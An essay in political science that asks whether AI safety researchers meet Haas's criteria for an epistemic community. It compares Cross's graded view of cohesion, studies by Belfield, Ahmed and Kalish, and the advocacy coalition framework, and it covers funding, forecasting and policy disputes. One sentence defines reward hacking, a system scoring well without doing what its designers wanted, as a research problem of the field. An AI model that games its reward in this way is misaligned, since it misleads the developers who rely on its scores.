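# Whether AI safety researchers meet the criteria of an epistemic community

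## What an epistemic community is

In the study of international relations, an epistemic community is a network of experts who share values, explanations of a problem, standards of evidence and a practical programme, and whom governments consult when they are unsure what to do. Political scientists have used the term this way since the early 1990s to describe groups such as atmospheric scientists, arms controllers and food-aid specialists. AI safety researchers now advise governments too, but it is an open question whether they form an epistemic community.

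AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Its technical core is alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The field includes engineers and governance specialists, and its boundaries are unsettled.

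Governments have formally asked these people for help. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of scientific reports. More than 100 AI experts contributed to the latest, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

The advisers agree most readily on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises the research priorities that AI researchers across the world agree on. Estimates of the size of the danger vary widely. Researchers often state their view as a "P(doom)", a personal probability that AI will cause extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for estimating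 it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a range from 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). Without LeCun, who is a prominent AI scientist but not a safety researcher, these estimates still range from about 50% to almost 100%.

There is also no established way to narrow these differences on policy. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a proposal addressed to a leading AI research conference, Bommasani (2025) found several mechanisms for producing evidence and a few new ones for summarising it, but none for forming a consensus. Governments are therefore consulting people who agree that the problem is important but disagree about much of the rest. How much this disagreement matters depends on what the members of an epistemic community must share.

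### The four criteria

*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can also claim authority on policy-relevant knowledge in that domain. Members may come from several disciplines. Four things unite them, and a group of road-safety engineers who advise a city council can illustrate each.

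The engineers have principled beliefs, the shared values that give a group its reason to act. They believe nobody should die because of a driver's momentary carelessness, so they spend their evenings at council meetings in addition to designing junctions.

Members of an epistemic community also share causal beliefs about what produces a problem and which actions would change the outcome. Road safety experts, for example, might believe that survival in a crash depends largely on speed at impact, and so expect narrower lanes to help much more than roadside posters. Haas suggested a demanding test for experts who work with formal models, in which an analyst could tell members from outsiders by checking whether their models share the same key variables and equations.

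Notions of validity are the group's own criteria for weighing and accepting claims. The engineers compare crash counts before and after a change with counts from similar streets that the council didn't change, and they give this evidence more weight than a resident's feeling that the road has become safer. Outsiders may well know that such criteria exist without being able to apply them.

Finally, the policy enterprise consists of common practices directed at a common set of problems, in the belief that this will improve human welfare. Auditing streets and writing design manuals would count. Engineers can disagree about whether to use roundabouts or traffic lights and still meet the criterion, because it requires common practices, not agreement on a single policy.

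Members need not be natural scientists. According to Haas, they are bonded by a "shared belief or faith in the verity and the applicability" of particular knowledge, which economists or lawyers can have as easily as chemists. The knowledge need not be correct either. Haas treated knowledge as accepted belief and set out to explain experts' influence, not to judge whether their advice was right. Whether AI safety researchers form an epistemic community therefore doesn't depend on whether they are right about AI.

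### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas explained the influence of such groups by a chain of three steps: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

He used "uncertainty" to mean a condition in which decision makers must choose without adequate information about their situation, or without the general knowledge needed to predict the results of each option. Politicians do not always notice this uncertainty, and it often takes a crisis or shock to break their habits and make them seek advice. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves, when news of a finding alarms both the public and officials. Uncertainty also weakens the influences that usually compete with expert advice, because a leader who cannot tell which policy would serve her interests has trouble choosing allies, and standard procedures may stop working.

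Experts then interpret the problem by describing the processes involved, how they are linked, and the likely consequences of acting or failing to act. Haas expressly excluded guesses about "the probability of discrete events occurring" from the information that governments need from experts. A P(doom) is such a guess. On his account, a minister needs the number less than an explanation of how a catastrophe would happen and what would prevent it. Wide disagreement over P(doom) is therefore weaker evidence against the existence of an epistemic community than disagreement over causes would be.

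A government may want such an interpretation to learn what caused a problem, how the problem relates to other issues, or even where its own interests lie, and to help it draft a policy. Politicians also sometimes call in experts to justify a decision they have already made and to share the blame if it goes badly. Haas argued that even then, the experts may push policy towards goals the politicians did not have in mind.

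In the last step, the experts' view becomes routine. Members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, and colleagues who took no part in the original argument work from its conclusions. *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (Adler and Haas, 1992), the closing article of the same special issue, argues that experts' influence persists mainly through the institutions they help create.

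The chain can break at the second step. Haas observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, governments have tended to decide more on political than on technical grounds. He did not say how deep the split has to be before this happens, which matters for AI safety because the field is so divided.

### Neighbouring kinds of group

Haas drew two grids to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups that try to shape policy. In the first, he sorted groups by whether their members share causal beliefs and principled beliefs.

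| | Causal beliefs shared | Causal beliefs unshared |
|---|---|---|
| **Principled beliefs shared** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **Principled beliefs unshared** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

In the second, he used the state of the group's knowledge and whether its members have common interests, meaning a common policy enterprise.

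| | Knowledge base consensual | Knowledge base disputed or absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests shared** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups, social movements and bureaucratic coalitions |
| **Interests unshared** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators and bureaucratic agencies |

Economists as a whole are a profession: they share methods and a body of knowledge, and they put these to use for all sorts of ends. Keynesians, who add common values and press for a definite set of projects, can be an epistemic community within it. Bureaucracies differ in another way, since they work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. (Coalitions of bureaucracies change rows between the two grids, presumably because agencies can want the same outcome without holding the same values.)

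The top row is the relevant one for AI safety. Members of an interest group or a social movement share goals, as members of an epistemic community do, but they have no agreed account of how the world works. One study in the special issue, on the management of whaling, classifies cetologists, who study whales, as the epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry as an economic interest group, and environmentalists as a lobbying coalition. If AI safety researchers had their alarm in common but little of their reasoning, they would belong in the right-hand cell with the environmentalists.

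One of the two rules Haas attached to this scheme allows members to disagree. When new information appears, they may hold "internal and often intense debates", which lead them to refine their ideas and reach a new consensus. Disagreement among experts therefore does not show that they are not an epistemic community. The rule does assume that the debate ends, but Haas said only that beliefs may converge "in the medium run", without specifying how long that is.

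Under the other rule, members who met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs would withdraw from the policy debate. An interest group would carry on, because its aims never depended on those beliefs. This is the sharpest distinction he drew between expertise and advocacy, but it is hard to apply because it concerns what people would do in a situation that may never arise. A group that has met no serious anomaly has neither passed nor failed the test. The rule is even harder to apply to a field whose central claims concern AI systems that do not exist yet, because fewer present facts can count as anomalies.

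### Cohesion as a matter of degree

For twenty years most scholars who used the concept treated it as a yes-or-no matter. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argued that epistemic communities "do not simply exist or not exist" and can be strong or weak. Her main hypothesis is that the more internally cohesive a community is, the more influence it is likely to have on policy. Cohesion, in her account, comes from professionalism, which she proposed to measure by four variables:

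- selection and training: how hard it is to get in and to rise, and how rigorous and uniform the preparation is;
- meetings: how often members see one another face to face, with particular weight on small informal gatherings;
- professional norms: shared protocol, procedure and standards for reaching consensus;
- common culture: a sense of purpose, identity and heritage that goes beyond team spirit.

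A community is judged by its overall strength across the four criteria. No criterion has a minimum score, so a community may be weak on one and strong on the others.

The list does not include agreement on substance, which makes the revision attractive for a divided field. Cross held that socialisation and personal relationships matter more to a community's strength than the validity of its shared knowledge, and that strong social ties can help members overcome an initial disagreement and so persuade outsiders. Her evidence includes 2009 interviews with generals and admirals on the European Union Military Committee, who told her that they reach consensus on military advice without difficulty. In 2005 the committee had helped craft a long-term vision for European defence, which the member states accepted. The case is suggestive, but the officers had similar training and overlapping careers,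 and they were describing their own cohesion. Influence could also produce cohesion, since a group that governments listen to gains money, meetings and prestige, all of which draw people together. Cross offered the link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis for comparative research to test.

Cohesion is one of several influences. Cross used a summary by the political scientist Anthony Zito to sort the conditions that earlier scholars had proposed into five groups.

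| Group of conditions | Experts are more likely to persuade when |
|---|---|
| Scope conditions | the issue is uncertain because it is complex or new; the uncertainty lasts and the issue is politically salient; decision makers are unhappy with past policies |
| Political opportunity | they have access to all the top decision makers they need; they anticipate what other actors want and will do |
| Phase of the policy process | they try to shape the terms of the first debate and not the decision itself; they work on the technical phase and leave broad political beliefs alone |
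| Coalition building | rival networks are less cohesive or less sure of their aims; members share a high level of professional norms and status |
| Coherence of the policy field | there are respected quantitative data; the issue involves natural and not social systems; the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions |

She disputed some of these. She argued that uncertainty is a nearly constant feature of world politics, so more of it need not mean more influence for experts. She also rejected the preference for natural science and counted diplomats, military officers and religious leaders among possible epistemic communities, if society recognises their expertise. AI safety fits the first row of the table well, because the issue is new, complex and politically prominent. It fits the last row less well, because its best-known numbers are personal probabilities.

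Even on the graded view, some groups don't qualify. Cross judges that campaigners for a free Tibet are probably not an epistemic community, because they are motivated by a moral imperative rather than professional expertise. Political scientists at their annual conference are not one either, because they have little overall agreement on policy. For Cross, members have to read the evidence in much the same way and draw common policy goals from it. Her requirement of shared goals is stricter than the 1992 definition, which requires common practices but allows for rival policies.

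### Whether anyone can apply the criteria

The political scientist Claire Dunlop raised the most persistent objection in *Epistemic Communities: A Reply to Toke* (2000). She defended the concept against a critic who thought it flattered scientists, but complained that nobody had said which of the four criteria matters most, or what happens when one changes and the others don't. For instance, members might change their policy enterprise to win allies but keep the same causal beliefs. She also quoted another scholar's remark that identifying these communities "can be a very difficult process". Members' beliefs are not public, so a researcher must first find the supposed members and get them to talk.

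It is unclear which criteria Haas considered most important. Dunlop read the original article as insisting on two, causal beliefs and notions of validity. In its closing pages, however, Haas wrote that any knowledge-based group may share criteria of validity and a policy enterprise, but that an epistemic community also shares principled and causal beliefs. Only causal beliefs appear in both Dunlop's pair and the pair Haas used to distinguish epistemic communities, so a group that lacks them would have difficulty qualifying on either reading.

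In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) counted 638 works across 54 disciplines that cited the 1992 article. Most used the term loosely for any group of experts who give policy advice, and few identified a community by its four kinds of belief. So when a writer calls AI safety researchers an epistemic community, that is little evidence that they meet the criteria until we know which sense the writer meant.

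Others object that the criteria are too static. *Introduction: The Dynamics of Epistemic Communities*, in *Sociological Research Online*, complains that in the policy literature such communities seem to emerge "almost 'naturally'" to meet a government's need, with members who quickly come to share beliefs. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (Machoň, 2023) treats Dunlop's challenge to the criteria as the most serious one and restates it as a complaint that they allow no change. That complaint is slightly overstated, because the criteria permit internal debate, which assumes that beliefs develop, and Adler and Haas expected communities to take up additional ideas as their political influence grew. But the framework does not account for a group whose consensus is still forming or has broken down, which is where one might place AI safety.

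Machoň's study of space debris shows how a researcher can work around the problem of observation. To decide whether several international space organisations counted as epistemic communities, he combined the 1992 definition with the later measures of cohesion. He looked at common culture, the selection and preparation of members, and the quality and frequency of meetings, relying mainly on founding documents, negotiating records and expert studies. He concluded that such communities had put debris on the agenda of a UN committee and had influenced the guidelines it later adopted. Membership rules and meetings leave written records, but causal beliefs often do not, so the social side of a community is easier to document than the intellectual side. An analyst who studies only what is easy to document will tend to find communities whose members have close social ties but agree less in their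 opinions.

### A strict test and a graded test

The stricter of two tests for AI safety researchers comes from Haas. Under this test, recognised experts form an epistemic community if and only if they share principled beliefs, causal beliefs, notions of validity and a policy enterprise, their debates tend towards consensus, and they would withdraw their advice if the causal beliefs failed. Experts who share values and aims but have no agreed account of causes are an interest group or a social movement, whatever their qualifications. Those who share knowledge but not values are a discipline or a profession.

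The graded test comes from Cross. It assesses how cohesive a group is from its selection and training, meetings, norms and culture. The result is a position on a scale and a prediction about the group's influence. The group must still have recognised expertise and derive its policy goals from that expertise.

The tests can lead to different conclusions about the same people. Suppose that a few hundred researchers went through the same training programmes, meet constantly and think of themselves as one field, but hold rival accounts of how AI could lead to disaster. They are not an epistemic community under the strict test, but under the graded test they may be one, with strong ties that could help them resolve their disagreement.

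## The case that AI safety researchers are an epistemic community

AI safety researchers look a lot like an epistemic community in everyday respects. Many read the same few books before joining the field, found work through the same careers service and post research on the same web forums. They also share a list of technical problems. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned philosophers' worries about existential risk into five research problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, or how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check.

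Writers with opposing views of AI safety have called its researchers an epistemic community, which is part of the label's appeal. One of these writers worked at a research centre on existential risk, and others are critics of the field.

### The AI community as a whole

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) used the concept of an epistemic community to explain why people who work on AI had won several political campaigns and to assess whether they would keep winning. He worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he knew the safety field as an insider.

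His cases run from 2013 to 2019. Researchers helped put lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves, on the agenda of a UN arms-control forum. Fifty of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean research institute, over its links with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. A 2015 conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. At Google, 3,000 employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, and two months later the company announced that it would not renew the contract.

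Belfield argued that the people behind these campaigns fitted the 1992 definition. He made his argument about their beliefs in one sentence, saying that they had joint policy projects and firmly shared views on causes and standards of evidence. He did not say what the causal beliefs were or cite a survey of them.

He dealt more thoroughly with the five groups of conditions, compiled by Cross, under which experts are likely to persuade. He thought three of them were clearly favourable. The issue was complex, new and politically prominent. Members had access to top decision makers in companies and governments, and had correctly anticipated what national delegations would want in the weapons talks. They had also shaped the debate about safe and beneficial AI before governments wrote their national strategies. He expected the novelty to fade and the terms of debate to become more fixed, so that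 opportunities for influence might shrink but probably wouldn't disappear. AI safety researchers can claim all three advantages.

The fourth condition, a coherent policy field, transfers less well. Belfield's examples of respected quantitative data were measurements of bias and of how often machine-learning systems make mistakes, which concern harms that already occur. He conceded that there would be no data on the humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons until armies deployed them, and that this might make the campaigners less persuasive. The problem is worse for AI catastrophe, because the most direct data would come from the catastrophe itself.

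On the fifth, cohesion, he judged the community "quite coherent" in pressing companies and governments to take the military and social effects of AI seriously. Members went to the same conferences and shared norms of open publication, and had boycotted a closed-access journal together. But he was unsure this cohesion would last, and left that as a key question for further research. Newcomers to a much larger field would not have spent years at the same small conferences, although university courses on AI ethics might make them more engaged with ethical questions. On military work, he thought the people who favoured an accommodation with the armed forces might turn out to be the more cohesive side.

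Other scholars had already doubted that experts on military AI were coherent enough to do what arms controllers had done for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Belfield replied by listing what the AI experts had achieved. This reply is weak because the other half of his paper attributes the same achievements to bargaining power, which came from AI specialists being scarce and expensive to replace and from consumer companies disliking bad publicity. Google might have dropped Project Maven for those reasons even if opposition to the project was the only view its employees shared.

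His group also extends far beyond AI safety. It includes researchers, students, campaigners, NGO staff and some technology workers, and his examples of its activism include a walkout by 20,000 Google employees and contractors over sexual harassment. The organisations he attributes to it range from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which does technical safety research, to the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which work on the present social harms of AI. Any causal belief that all these people share must be very general, perhaps that AI will seriously affect society and that its developers can influence those effects. A belief that general wouldn't help a minister understand how a catastrophe might happen.

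### Four places where the field makes knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and society, and four colleagues at Princeton defined the community much more narrowly. Their study, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. In a talk summary published by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they contend that several overlapping communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". These communities came together through an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.

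Their theory comes from the sociology of science, not international relations. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used the term "epistemic cultures" for the arrangements through which a field comes to know what it knows. She compared the way particle physicists make knowledge, in huge collaborations around a single detector, with the way molecular biologists do, in small laboratories. Every field that produces knowledge has an epistemic culture, even if its members disagree about causes, so having one does not show that a group passes Haas's test.

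Ahmed and her colleagues use the phrase "epistemic community", but they define it as a community with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This definition covers two of Haas's criteria, principled beliefs and notions of validity, but omits the policy enterprise and causal beliefs. Causal beliefs are the criterion a group most needs to meet.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography of how the community develops and maintains itself, based on observation of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed said in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team began with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Starting there probably made the field look more uniform than it is, since a fund committed to effective altruism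 tends to support people close to the movement. But not all recipients were insiders. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some were computer science professors who used the money to take a semester off teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

The first of the four sites is online community-building, through forums and career advice. Ahmed told Overthink that a common reading list included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. The careers service 80,000 Hours ranked problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, presented AI safety as neglected, and listed jobs in it. On the forums, people posted research without peer review and others quickly built on it.

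A 2023 survey reported in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* supports this part of the account. Respondents listed the four things that had most influenced their careers. University groups came up in 25% of the answers, 80,000 Hours in 20% and effective altruism conferences in 12%. The team behind the survey was funding all of these, so it had an interest in the result, but respondents named their influences without prompting. These influences are the kind of common selection and training that Cross counted towards cohesion.

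Forecasting, the second site, produces estimates of when very capable AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Ahmed asked what it means to produce knowledge about something so speculative. She observed that the community has its own polling organisations, which generate statistics on how many people expect AI to kill everyone and pass them to journalists and policymakers. Forecasts and polls give a group a common vocabulary for its worries, but they don't require its members to agree on how the feared event would happen. Two forecasters can both estimate a 10% risk while imagining entirely different disasters.

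The third site is research papers, where Ahmed's evidence is mixed. She found a shared problem, how to align AI with human values, and a shared outline of the work: find out what people value, build it into the system, then test the result under many conditions. But she told Overthink that the community defines AI safety so loosely that its members struggle to show measurable signs that they have made a system safer. She thought bounded technical fixes, such as watermarking chatbot-written text, were useful but doubted that they would do much about the worst cases. If members do lack an agreed sign of success, this counts against their having shared notions of validity. The team pursued the question in a second study, which asked people what it means to work on alignment.

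Prize competitions are the fourth. Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. FTX then filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead advised entrants to save their work for a similar contest at another foundation, Open Philanthropy. That contest sought considerations that might change the foundation's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how much catastrophic risk it posed. Schukraft (2023), announcing the winners, reported 135 submissions. The network thus lost one of its main funders but continued much the same practice under another. The contests also count somewhat against the charge of groupthink, since both sponsors offered money for arguments that might change their views.

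*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that Ahmed and colleagues concluded that close-knit networks and shared jargon give the community influence, but that its heavy reliance on trust and reputation risks intellectual monoculture. Cross argues that informal relationships make a community more persuasive. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

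Close ties can also make a group look more unanimous from outside than it is. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimated that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from the safety field. She said non-expert readers might take their views for the consensus among AI experts. Her co-author Klaudia Jaźwińska considers this a distortion. Within the community, Ahmed met people who wore effective altruism merchandise and told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. She also told Overthink that the community is "very divided" on regulation.

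The study warrants some caution. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that its contributors reviewed one another's papers, and many of them were critics of the same industry. Ahmed herself had worked at the AI Now Institute, which Belfield counted among the AI community's own creations. She would therefore belong to the epistemic community he described, while studying the one she described from the outside. But the label depends most on whether AI safety people form a tight network with its own ways of working, and a hostile observer has less reason than they do to describe them favorably on that point.

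### Great-power rivalry as the obstacle

AI safety researchers may be an epistemic community even though their influence on policy has been limited. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis in government at William & Mary, Kalish (2025) asked why a transnational coalition of "researchers, scientists, and advocates" had not gained lasting influence on policy in the United States and China. He compared the two countries from 2015 to 2024 and concluded that the AI safety community had acquired many of the attributes of an epistemic community, but that competition between the great powers had limited its effect.

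In the United States, the Biden administration was at first receptive to safety regulation, but after political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate, the government went back to treating AI deployment as a strategic matter. In China, the state supported AI ethics principles and experts took part in its institutions, but policy prioritized ideological conformity and national security. Kalish concludes that governments can sideline even a robust expert community when its agenda conflicts with their ideas of power and technological dominance.

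This is a legitimate defence, because Haas's definition doesn't require an epistemic community to succeed. But his theory predicts the same outcome when experts have split into factions, because governments then tend to decide on political grounds. Rivalry and disagreement were both present in the years Kalish studied, so it is hard to say which was responsible. Rivalry alone can't be decisive in every case, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty during the Cold War, and the political scientist Emanuel Adler credits nuclear strategists and scientists with a key role in it.

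Later events partly support his account and partly complicate it. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association "a pivotal moment" for the governance of advanced AI in China, though they expect domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension to constrain it. Experts who build an institution have reached at least the beginning of Haas's last step. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a contest essay, argues that American and Chinese researchers cooperated more on AI governance while cooperation on policy broke down. Its examples include the International Dialogues on AI Safety and a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that produced a bilateral glossary of AI terms. If the essay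 is right, political rivalry blocked the experts' influence more than their contact with one another, which is roughly what Kalish's argument requires.

### Which criteria have evidence behind them

Together, the three works make a good case that AI safety researchers form a community in the social sense. They document shared recruitment channels, frequent contact, a common vocabulary, access to governments, and a network that survived the collapse of a major funder. On Cross's graded test, this evidence would place the researchers partway up the scale.

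Support is more uneven across Haas's four criteria. It is strongest for shared principled beliefs, because Ahmed and her colleagues describe common reading and recruitment, although some people evidently join for the social contact. On shared notions of validity, the sources describe practices (forum posts, forecasts, contests) but don't measure whether members would accept the same evidence as settling a question. On the shared policy enterprise, Belfield describes real campaigns, but most of them concern subjects other than catastrophic risk. Support is weakest for shared causal beliefs. Belfield asserts that they exist without naming them, Ahmed and her colleagues define an epistemic community in a way that doesn't require them, and Kalish claims that the researchers have many of the attributes of an epistemic community, which could be true even if they lack this one.

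The findings of the three works cannot simply be added together, because they describe different groups: everyone active on AI and its effects, a network around effective altruism, and a coalition that includes advocates. Shared beliefs in the first group and close ties in the second would not make either an epistemic community. Later writers have tended to overlook this problem. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, applies the label, taken from earlier work, to researchers in alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance, whom it describes as sharing methods, funding networks and a commitment to catastrophic risk. Even this description, among the most generous uses of the label, does not mention a shared account of how a catastrophe would happen.

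## The case that AI safety is an advocacy coalition or a social movement

Two well-developed concepts in political science, the advocacy coalition and the social movement, may each describe AI safety better than Haas's concept of an epistemic community. Members of such groups need a common cause and some willingness to cooperate, but they can campaign together without agreeing on how a catastrophe would happen.

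### Sabatier's framework

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s, partly because they thought theories of policymaking neglected scientific and technical information. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) defines a coalition as actors who share "policy core beliefs" and significantly coordinate their behaviour. Anyone who tries to influence a policy can belong to one, including officials, company staff, campaigners, scientists and journalists, so a coalition that contains many experts is not necessarily a group of experts.

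The framework sorts beliefs into three tiers. Deep core beliefs are basic values that people bring to any subject, such as the view that the state should protect people from their own mistakes. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one policy area. In road safety, examples might be that speed causes most deaths and that councils should slow traffic. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as whether cameras work better than speed humps.

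Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith hypothesized that coalition members largely agree on the policy core and less on secondary matters, and that they give up a secondary belief before they admit a weakness in the core. They also expected the line-up of allies and opponents to stay much the same for about a decade when the core is in dispute, so they advised researchers to study a policy over ten years or more. The evidence for these hypotheses is mixed, since some studies found stable coalitions and others found members defecting.

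Most policy areas have one to five coalitions. Their members may coordinate weakly, by exchanging information and adjusting their own plans, or strongly, by making and carrying out a joint plan. In a heated conflict, they tend to exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are. The framework's term for this is the "devil shift".

Sabatier and Haas differ most over the role of shared beliefs. In Haas's epistemic community, shared causal beliefs come from expert analysis and give the group its authority. Members of Sabatier's advocacy coalition use their beliefs to filter new information, and Weible and Nohrstedt report evidence that learning within a coalition reinforces what its members already think.

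### Which tier the disputes fall in

The fullest account of AI safety as a movement is Campos and Schiff's handbook chapter on philanthropy, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They describe the people and organisations that use private donations to reduce extreme risks from AI. They trace the sector's culture to effective altruism, an online subculture devoted to reasoning better, and transhumanism, which looks forward to a "post-human" future.

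These origins suggest a deep core of beliefs that the survival and flourishing of civilisation matter enormously and that careful calculation is a good guide to protecting them. The policy core would include the beliefs that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments and companies should prioritise preventing one. Secondary beliefs would include views on which safety tests to require and which training programmes to fund.

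Some of the field's seemingly secondary disputes reflect more basic disagreements. Open Philanthropy, the sector's main funder, gave $30 million to OpenAI. Critics said the grant had helped OpenAI speed up AI progress. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. The dispute depends on whether AI companies founded by people worried about AI make the world safer or more dangerous. Campos and Schiff report a similar disagreement, which depends on how hard alignment is, over whether to use language models to automate safety research or to halt advanced development until a technical solution is in sight.

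These questions concern the main causes of the problem and the general direction of policy, so they belong in the policy core. On a strict reading, then, AI safety is not a single coalition. The field's history also supports this conclusion. Campos and Schiff date the main division to 2015 and 2016, when Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky gained influence with a less pessimistic view of alignment and an expectation of gradual progress. They say that these positions underlay many of the field's disagreements over the following decade. The framework predicts such long-lasting divisions between rival coalitions, and this one is within AI safety.

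Weible and Ingold define coalitions more loosely in *What are advocacy coalitions and why do they matter?*, as alliances around a shared policy goal whose members have similar worldviews. Most AI safety researchers have similar goals compared with people who want almost no regulation of AI. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* that even specialists find it hard to separate the tiers of belief. The number of coalitions therefore depends on the policy in question. AI safety researchers may form one coalition on whether governments should regulate the most advanced AI, but at least two on whether companies should be building it now.

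### Opponents, allies and a young policy area

The looser reading fits American politics well, because AI safety has organised opponents there. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, calls the two major factions of earlier AI policy "accelerationists" and "safetyists". He says accelerationist political action committees have $200 million. One network of these committees, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. By spring 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million.

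It is less clear who belongs on the safety side. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US* applied the advocacy coalition framework to the Biden years and identified two coalitions, one that wanted minimal regulation and another, labelled "ethical regulationists", that wanted stricter controls. Safety researchers who favour regulation would presumably share the second coalition with AI ethics campaigners, who work on present harms such as bias.

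Campos and Schiff found that the two communities had largely failed to form alliances, although their goals made them natural allies. Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, had founded an institute that aimed to launch a "Slow AI" movement in 2022. She nonetheless severely criticised the later call for an AI pause because it emphasised extinction. People who want similar policies for different reasons do not always cooperate, and an advocacy coalition requires coordination.

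AI safety's ties to industry have been much closer. Campos and Schiff borrow an analogy that likens them to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. The advocacy coalition framework can accommodate such ties because it classifies people rather than employers, so staff at one AI company may belong to opposing coalitions. But these friendships make it harder to tell who opposes whom.

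AI policy may also be too young to have settled coalitions. Ingold and colleagues identify a "nascent" policy area by a new issue (or a new way of framing an old one), an absence of existing policies, and uncertainty about which level of government should act. They expect beliefs in such areas to be fluid and fragmented, and shared beliefs to be a weak guide to who cooperates with whom. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American legislators, describes early AI policy as this kind of area, with no settled coalitions and broad support from both parties.

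Some of that has changed. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, several American states have AI laws, and both sides now have well-funded political organisations. But Americans still disagree about which level of government should regulate AI, and whether federal law should override state laws. The AI safety organisations are older than the policy area. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000 and has worked on the dangers of AI since 2005. Its staff have had two decades to develop their beliefs, but far less time to act on them in legislative disputes.

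### What a social movement would look like

A social movement tries to change society by mobilising the public. It accepts members without special expertise and is united more by shared values than by agreed knowledge. AI safety has always met part of this description. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) compared belonging to the community with being a progressive or a conservative, since people join by sharing its concerns, without any formal procedure. Frazier asked whether it was only a collection of people with vague worries or a movement that could mobilise popular support.

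For most of its history, the AI safety community did little mobilising. Campos and Schiff call it an elite movement and compare it to the communities around open-source software and nuclear safety. Its founders presented AI risk mainly as a technical problem, whereas early climate and animal welfare campaigners presented their causes as social problems, which gave ordinary people something to do, such as recycling or eating less meat. Alignment research has no obvious equivalent for people without a background in computer science.

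The field's money came from very few people. Open Philanthropy had granted the field $330 million by 2023, and in 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Campos and Schiff warn that depending on so few donors leaves a movement vulnerable when one of them gets into trouble, as the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's business showed. A philanthropic network of this kind can pay for research and lobbying but has few people to mobilize for protests.

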